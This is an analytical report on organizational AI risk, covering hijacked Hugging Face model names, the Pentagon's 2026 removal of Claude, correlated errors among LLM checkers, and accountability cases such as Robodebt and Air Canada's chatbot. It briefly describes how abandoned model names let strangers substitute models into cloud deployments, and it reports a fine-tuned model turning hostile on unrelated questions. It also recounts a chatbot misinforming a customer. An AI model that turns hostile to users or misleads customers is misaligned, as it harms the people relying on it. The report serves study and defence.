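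If the original model disappears, software that tries to load it gets an error, which may prompt someone to investigate. But publishers can transfer a model to a new owner, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working and its users have no reason to update the name. If the old publisher later deletes its account and a stranger registers the account name, a model the stranger uploads under the old name takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

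Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells services to protect against such problems. But they demonstrated the weakness by taking over abandoned names and getting Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to run their replacement models. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had gone and blocking their deployment on its service.

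These models lack an owner in a slightly different sense, because the missing owner is the publisher. A hospital could have a conscientious owner for a diagnostic tool and still receive a stranger's model under the same name the next time the tool downloads its files. Listing the model's name in an inventory would not help, because the name would not change. The hospital would need to keep its own copy of the files or check their digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters them.

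### How often do agencies shut AI down?

Organizations do shut down some AI on purpose. FedScoop reported that 9 percent of the uses in the 2025 federal inventory were retired, which comes to roughly 325. The Pentagon also stopped supporting its shared platform for developing AI. The 9 percent isn't an annual rate, though, and it doesn't show how many other uses should have ended.

A model can lose its owner when one part of the organization stops using it. If B buys a new complaint sorter and truthfully marks its old one as retired, the inventory will list the model as shut down even though D's copy is still ranking kitchens.

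The federal inventory doesn't count orphaned models, and agencies don't have to report whether anyone in the office using a model can still repair it. An auditor could get a rough figure by picking 200 operating uses from the inventory at random and asking each office who maintains the model. If 20 offices couldn't name anyone, the estimate would be 10 percent, give or take about 4 points. It would leave out unlisted models such as D's copy, which are the most likely to have no owner.

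## What happens when many units depend on the same foundation model?

When several units rely on one model, they can all lose it at once if the supplier withdraws it or the organization bans it. In 2026, for example, the Department of Defense ordered its components and contractors to remove Anthropic's Claude. The units can also all get the same wrong answers from a shared model, which is harder to notice because nothing stops working.

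### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude was the first of the most advanced commercial models to run inside the government's classified networks. It got there through Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*. In March 2026, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. An officer who got an odd answer from Claude might therefore have had to ask Anthropic about the model, Amazon about the servers or Palantir about the software around it.

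Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

The talks failed, and on February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The department later limited the ban to contractors' work on defense contracts.

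### Seven months of orders and deadlines

Hegseth gave the military six months to remove Anthropic's products. On March 6, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told senior leaders to do so within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. On April 2 she signed a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense, which obtained the April memo and the later notice to contractors, reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* that the main difference was that Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

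| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline or progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announced the ban | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies sent her first memo | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies sent her second memo | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issued its own order | September 29 |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory notified its contractors | Report by August 1, remove by September 1 |
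| September 10 | Under Secretary Emil Michael briefed reporters | About 90 percent moved |
| October 11 | Palantir's Shyam Sankar spoke on television | "Already been replaced" |

It was unusually clear who was in charge. Davies, rather than the CDAO, gave the order, and only she could grant exemptions. CBS News reported that she would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and only if the component had a plan to reduce the risk.

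The order then moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long, and the laboratory's notice came seven weeks after that. Of the 180 days, 98 had passed by July 9, though some of the laboratory's contractors had heard about the order earlier. The notice gave contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems.

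A dangerous fault in Claude would presumably have made everyone move faster, but each level would still have had to find out who below it used the model, and the contractors' search would have been just as hard.

Michael's 90 percent, which Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, is hard to interpret. He was talking about classified systems, but he could have meant 90 percent of systems, users or requests. Calculating any of these also requires a reasonably complete list of where Claude was running, and in February the department still couldn't give a full count of its AI.

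### Where Claude was hard to find

Software companies often build on each other's products, so people using an application may not know it relies on Claude, as Breaking Defense points out. Contractors had to investigate their own systems and report through an online form.

Even a contractor may not know which models its product contains. Unit C's contractor, for example, might have bought the relevant part of its product from another company. If the invented department banned M and the contractor had never asked that company which model it used, the contractor could truthfully answer that it knew of no use of M. A record of which product contains which model would save most of the work of finding out.

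Replacing Claude also meant replacing what people had built with it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one source said Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

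It's unclear how far a ban should reach in such cases. The laboratory's notice covered all products and services provided by Anthropic, which arguably doesn't include a program that an engineer wrote with Claude Code last year. The program will run without Claude. A prompt is more closely tied to the model, because staff may have spent months adjusting it until Claude gave the answers they wanted, and another model may respond differently to the same words.

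### Did the removal go smoothly?

Officials, contractors and anonymous sources gave conflicting accounts.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did Maven stop using Claude? | "Months ago", Michael said on September 10 | Claude was still in Maven in late September, sources told the BBC |
| How long would it take to recertify systems? | It could take months, a contractor said in March | It could take 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system, said Joe Saunders of the contractor RunSafe Security |
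| Did the work suffer? | There was no operational impact, Sankar said in October | Staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel, an official said in March |

Both accounts of Maven could be accurate if Palantir had changed the standard model while some users' workflows still relied on Claude. Michael was responsible for the change and Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer, so each had reason to describe it as finished. The anonymous sources may have seen only one part of a large system. Logs of which model answered each request would settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

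The recertification estimates may describe different kinds of work. Saunders was talking about replacing one system with another, and the department may treat a new model inside Maven as a smaller change. If his range had applied to Maven, the work would have lasted until at least March 2027. If Michael's account is right, the department either recertified Maven much faster or decided that it didn't need the full process, in which case somebody would have had to accept the risk of skipping it.

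Sankar's statement could be true even if analysts lost a lot of time. An analyst can spend a day in Excel on something that used to take ten minutes without any operation failing. In March, one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster. These are impressions, and the March complaints came before the replacements were well established.

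The seven months is probably longer than a willing organization would need. Some staff deliberately delayed replacing Claude, and the technology chief of one federal agency planned to delay too, betting that the dispute would end first. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

The bet is still open. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic on August 27 but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), while an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate one by two votes to one on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit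 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### Three checkers with the same weakness

Shared errors are harder to deal with than the ban, where everyone involved at least knew which model to look for. Organizations often use other models to catch a model's mistakes, and those models may make the same ones.

Suppose unit C has three AI checkers decide whether each license application contains an error, and each checker is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in

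0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 percent of cases. That is about one application in 8,000.

Now suppose that half of each checker's errors have a common cause, such as a type of lease that all three misread. The common cause affects 2.5 percent of applications, and all three checkers get every one of those wrong. Coincidental failures add less than 0.002 percentage points, so all three are wrong in about 2.5 percent of cases, or one in 40. This is 200 times as often as before, though each checker is as accurate as it was.

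| Share of each checker's errors with a common cause | All three wrong | At least two wrong, so a majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 0.7% |
| One tenth | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Half | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, all three checkers fail together about 40 times as often as independent checkers would. Shared errors affect a majority vote less, but when half of the errors are shared, the vote only reduces the error rate from 5 to 2.7 percent.

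C's staff would also have trouble noticing. If they look only at applications on which the checkers disagree, they will never see the ones that all three got wrong. They might even tell the central technology office that the system is reliable because the checkers almost always agree.

### How much do different models' mistakes overlap?

If C took its three checkers from different companies, it might hope that their errors would be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models' errors are independent, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. This avoids treating two models as similar just because both are usually right.

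When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time for the average pair. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

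More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. The researchers' regression for Helm implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both missed. Being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. The source of the models mattered more on Hugging Face, where a shared company added 7 points and a shared underlying architecture added 8.

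Models sold under different brands can make almost the same mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 each got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A department that bought both to get variety would have got almost no variety in their errors.

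Some of the agreement may have innocent explanations. A question can have one wrong answer that is much more plausible than the others, and if the official answer is mistaken, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one. The measure also covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often they miss the same question, which is what C needs to know.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment in which models judged which of two answers was better. The most advanced models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

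n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. The experiment's six advanced judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five judges with public weights raised the equivalent number to 3.8, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the advanced judges.

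Other tests also found a lot of overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison probably overstates how similar the models are. When something surprising happens, any two sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, and the figures for people come from separate research that may have used different kinds of questions.

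Variety can also waste money if it means adding weak models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting didn't show which model to trust.

C would do better to measure whether its candidate models make the same mistakes than to count how many developers they come from. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge, from different model families, shared more errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. In that small experiment, a second judge helped most when its mistakes differed from the first's, for example when one was reluctant to decide and the other was decisive. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*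 (2026) gives an example in which a varied group of models with an average accuracy of 72 percent answers correctly, while a group averaging 81 percent fails because nearly all its GPT models make the same mistake.

### Can a more accurate model make joint decisions worse?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than what it replaced. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single variety of crop.

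In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can get its ranking from a human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

If two firms use the same algorithm and it overlooks the best candidate, neither is likely to hire that person. If the firm that chooses second has its own evaluator, that evaluator assesses the candidate independently.

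The proof is short. Let U_A be the average quality of the first hire when the firm that chooses first uses the algorithm, and U_H the same when it uses a human. For the second hire, let U_AH be the average quality when the firm choosing first uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, and define U_AA and U_HH in the same way. Now pick an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with either method:

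U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

Each side adds the quality of a firm's hire when it chooses first to the quality when it chooses second, because the two are equally likely. The left side is also the total quality of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used human evaluators, the total would be U_H + U_HH. This is higher because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for the firm choosing second, which makes U_HH greater than U_AH. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, both firms will strictly prefer it, even though together they would still hire better people without it.

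The proof depends on two conditions. First, a less accurate firm must leave better candidates for its rival. Second, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The result also applies only to a range of accuracy, since an algorithm that ranked everyone perfectly would give the two firms the best two candidates.

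The same thing could happen if two inspectors each picked a kitchen from D's ranking. Each might find the ranking better than their own judgment, but if it missed the most dangerous kitchen, neither would go there.

Later papers treat this effect as less serious. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can combine several models and so at least match the results of separate models. In its comparison, the shared combination did best, separate models did almost as well, and a single shared model did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

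These replies are convincing about average quality, provided that the combined models err differently. They are less convincing about a person whom every model rejects. Kim and colleagues used 20 language models to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but using 20 models gave them far fewer than 20 separate chances.

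In the simulation, employers got the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models shared more errors than randomly selected ones. Among the language models, results were worst when all employers used the same one. Avoiding a single shared model therefore seems worthwhile, but choosing a clearly worse model for the sake of variety often won't be.

### Does it help to use several suppliers?

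Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He argued mainly that the leading model changes every month, so a military with a single supplier could get stuck with one that had fallen behind. Sankar said in an interview that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build AI applications choose which of these to use. An official told Vincent that the aim on GenAI.mil is to avoid "AI vendor lock".

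Using several suppliers seems right as protection against losing one. If the Pentagon had already had a second approved model in Maven in February, it could have moved much of the work within days and spent the remaining time on the difficult cases. It also limits the damage from a bad update. If four models each handle a quarter of the work, a fault in one affects only that quarter.

Using several suppliers does less to reduce shared errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, three advanced models from three companies would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. An open-weight model might add more variety, but the evidence comes from judging pairs of chatbot answers, which differs greatly from reading intelligence reports, so the department would have to test this on its own work.

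Part of the dependence has also merely shifted to Palantir. Maven's users can now switch models, but still only through Palantir. A fault in how Palantir passes documents to the models would affect every user, whichever model they chose, and the department would be no better able to replace Palantir than it was to replace Anthropic.

Using more models also makes monitoring harder. Suppose a unit that checks 500 outputs a month divides its work equally among four models, so that it checks 125 outputs from each. If one model's error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, the unit needs to check about 750 of that model's outputs before the rise reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. That takes six months, instead of the month and a half it would take with a single model. By the end of those six months, the supplier may well have released a new version.

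Errors can also increase without any model changing. Suppose one model is wrong 2 percent of the time and another 4 percent, and staff send a tenth of their work to the weaker one. The overall error rate is 2.2 percent. If staff start sending the weaker model six tenths of their work because it's faster, the rate rises to 3.2 percent. The increase would come from hundreds of small choices by users, none of whom did anything wrong, and each supplier could truthfully say that its model hadn't changed.

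A large organization can solve much of this by combining samples from all units that use the same model. If 20 units each check 125 outputs a month, together they have 2,500, and a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 percent across all of them is about 3.6 standard errors in a single month. The Pentagon has far more than 20 units. Combining samples requires someone to collect them and a label on every output showing which model produced it. People also have to do at least some of the checking, since an AI checker with the same weakness would miss the same mistakes.

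For a single unit, it probably makes more sense to use one model for each task and keep a second one ready. The unit could run the second model on the same 500 outputs each month and have someone read the cases where the two disagree. That avoids splitting the sample and gives an early sign when either model changes. It also shows whether the second model still works before the unit has to rely on it. Different units could choose different main models, so that a ban or a bad update wouldn't affect them all at once.

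## Who is held to account when harm is done?

In four well-documented cases, people who said an automated system had harmed them got a court, tribunal or official inquiry to investigate. Two of the systems belonged to governments and two to companies. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a simple formula, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model that gave benefit applications a risk score. Neither government used a modern language model, but their cases are still the most informative because investigators could read internal documents and question officials under oath. Few outsiders have had such access to organizations using newer AI.

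### Robodebt: a formula that assumed steady pay

Australia bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the earnings people had reported with a fortnightly average, calculated by dividing their annual income in tax records by 26. If the average was higher than the reported figure, the department's system sent the person a request to show that they had not underreported. If they couldn't, it sent a demand for repayment.

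The formula fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the formula wrongly produces A$13,000 of undeclared income.

Officials in Human Services designed the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers.

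The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces in detail how the doubts then disappeared in stages. In February 2015, Human Services asked the social services minister, Scott Morrison, for permission to develop the plan. The Royal Commission read the department's brief as acknowledging that averaging would require a change in the law. The brief projected about 867,000 reviews and savings of roughly A$1 billion. Morrison agreed to further work. When the proposal reached a cabinet committee five weeks later, it mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle.

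Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging. The anti-corruption commission found that he knew averaging would be central to the scheme and meant to mislead them. Social Services dropped its objection and did not check what Human Services went on to build.

By the end of 2016, the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had by then discovered that Human Services was averaging after all. The anti-corruption commission found that she misled the Ombudsman instead of explaining this. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating within the law. Human Services had also hired the consulting firm PwC to help with the scheme's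 problems. According to the Royal Commission, the department paid PwC in full for a nearly finished report that it never received.

Some people who challenged their debts won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme carried on until 2019. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government kept applying the formula to everyone else. It stopped only after its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

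### What happened to the people responsible?

The government promised to refund what it had wrongly collected and cancel the remaining debts. A court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Consequences for individuals came later and were much milder. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". The preface to the commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. In September 2024, a separate public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. It could not punish those who had left.

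The Royal Commission had also referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An official watchdog then found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy started a new investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, eleven years after cabinet ministers approved the scheme, the anti-corruption commission concluded that Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation.

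The two commissions disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had been warned about averaging and had done nothing to make sure the departments dealt with the legal problem. The anti-corruption commission thought he had no reason to be suspicious. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio. Ministers on the committee met for hours at a time over six to eight weeks and mostly relied on summaries by the Department of Finance. Morrison's own department had certified that the plan needed no new law.

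The anti-corruption commission is probably right that no minister can recheck 51 proposals, but its reasoning excuses almost everyone. The minister relied on the head of his department, who relied on his staff, who relied on Withnell. The commission accepts that a minister is ultimately responsible for a misleading proposal, but says this need not mean the minister personally failed. It also says that serious maladministration is often not corruption, so it could agree with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and still clear four of the six people.

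Besides dishonesty, the Royal Commission blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager, and "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch that developed the scheme. The branch's staff had not properly involved their own department's lawyers. The commission thought that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in 2015, at least until parliament changed the law. But it found both departments' in-house legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*), so the independence of the advice would have mattered as much as getting it.

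### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefits from an office of the tax authority. From 2013, the office used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of errors or fraud, and staff then checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

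The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, investigated the model and reported in July 2020. It found that the office had broken the law and discriminated against applicants by using whether they were Dutch as one of the risk indicators. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data. It formally imposed the fine on the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the tax authority's data.

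However, the model was only one part of the scandal. It selected people for checks, but other rules determined the consequences. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, describes an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove they had paid a €300 contribution could have to return the full €10,000. Many victims also came to the office's attention through investigations of childcare agencies, in which officials treated whole groups of parents as suspects. A fair model would have spread the harm more evenly without preventing it.

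The office had a similar problem with legal advice. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer there, wrote in a memo that it had treated about 300 parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

The committee said that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The courts were supposed to check the others, but the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), again found failures in all three branches of government and warned that something similar could happen again.

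Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state broad immunity for its official work. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

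### Air Canada's chatbot

The harm in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was tiny by comparison, and a Canadian small-claims tribunal had little trouble holding the airline responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It linked to a page that correctly said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim.

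Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that the customer should have checked the linked page, since the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

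The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada submitted so little evidence that the tribunal never learned how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a language model. The tribunal did not need to find out who wrote the chatbot's answers, whether a supplier was involved, or who should have noticed that the answers contradicted the airline's policy. An employee had admitted to Moffatt months earlier that the chatbot's words were misleading and had promised to report the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

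### Does Workday answer for its customers' hiring?

Workday sells software that companies use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

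Workday replied that US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California mostly disagreed. She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for its customers. But the law also covers an employer's agents, and an employer that lets Workday's software reject applicants may have made Workday its agent. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job.

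At the hearing, Lin had asked about a supplier that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who didn't know about this could not be guilty of intentional discrimination. If the supplier could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that the rule on agents exists to close this gap.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that employers use its tools in different ways. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court ruled that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to all the applicants, however much weight each employer gives its scores. This was a preliminary decision with a low standard of proof.

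A year later, the two sides fought over evidence that could show whether the tools discriminate. Workday had tested them for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026, that it could keep the results secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The customers own that data under Workday's standard contract (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But the applicants had already asked some of those customers for the data and been told to get it from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

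This data matters because, like a small fault shared by several units, a bias shared by many employers may show up only when somebody combines their figures. Suppose 200 older and 200 younger applicants, all equally qualified, apply to one employer, and the software gives a good score to 16 percent of the older group and 20 percent of the younger. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.038

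or 3.8 percentage points, so the employer would reasonably attribute a gap of 4 points to chance. Across 100 such employers, the same gap would be more than 10 standard errors.

Workday lost again on June 22, when Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law. That law makes a supplier directly liable for its own part in hiring, rather than only sharing its customers' liability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July, it failed to get permission to appeal immediately on whether applicants can sue over unintentional age discrimination (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

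On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the other proposed groups could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that two companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. This description may well be accurate. But few rejected applicants can afford to sue alone, so if the argument succeeds, the more suppliers divide up the work of building and running a system, the harder they will be to sue.

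Judge Lin is due to hear arguments on the class action in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Even if Workday is found liable, its customers could be liable too. A lawyer quoted in Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) said the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes.

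| Case | What the organization has had to do | What has happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Refund and cancel debts, pay compensation | Two findings of corruption, 12 people in breach of the code of conduct, no prosecutions |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Compensate parents, pay a fine | The cabinet resigned; prosecutors declined to investigate |
| Air Canada | Pay about C$812 | Nothing publicly known |
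| Workday | Defend the lawsuit | Nothing publicly known |

### Do learning systems leave a gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a gap in responsibility. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it would do. But a system that keeps learning in use can come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming anyone for what such a machine does would be unjust, and that society must either stop using these machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

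The four cases give this argument little support. Robodebt used a fixed formula rather than learning from data, and lawyers had objected to the formula before the scheme started. The Dutch model fits better, since it learned from examples and the staff who acted on its scores couldn't see the reasons for them. But somebody chose to give it nationality as an input, and other people chose to demand full repayment. In Air Canada's case, the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answer was accurate, not whether anyone could have predicted the answer. Lin's hypothetical supplier leaves a different kind of gap, because one party knows exactly what the tool does and the other makes the decision.

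Experiments support Matthias better than these cases do. Before Betley and colleagues published their results in 2025, a team that fine-tuned a model on insecure code could hardly have foreseen that it would give hostile answers to unrelated questions, so it would have been unfair to blame the team for the first such answer. The result is now well known, and a team that tests only for coding errors has a much weaker excuse. These gaps can shrink as people learn how models fail, although new models may fail in new ways.

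In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He points out that holding someone responsible can mean judging what an act reveals about them, asking for their reasons, or blaming or punishing them. A case that rules out one of these practices may still allow another. Tigard thinks the practices are flexible enough to cover new technology, and that people can even hold a machine to account in a limited sense by correcting it.

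Robodebt shows why it helps to separate these practices. The anti-corruption commission could force Withnell and Wilson to give their reasons, but a criminal court could not use what they admitted. The public got an explanation, and partly for that reason a prosecution became less likely. Tigard is therefore right that responsibility rarely vanishes. He is less helpful about organizations where somebody could answer but nobody with authority asks. Australia got full answers only after a change of government and a Royal Commission. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) puts the commission's budget at about A$30 million.

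### Does the nearest person get the blame?

Madeleine Elish worried more about the wrong person being blamed than about nobody being blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the technology, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the people at the controls.

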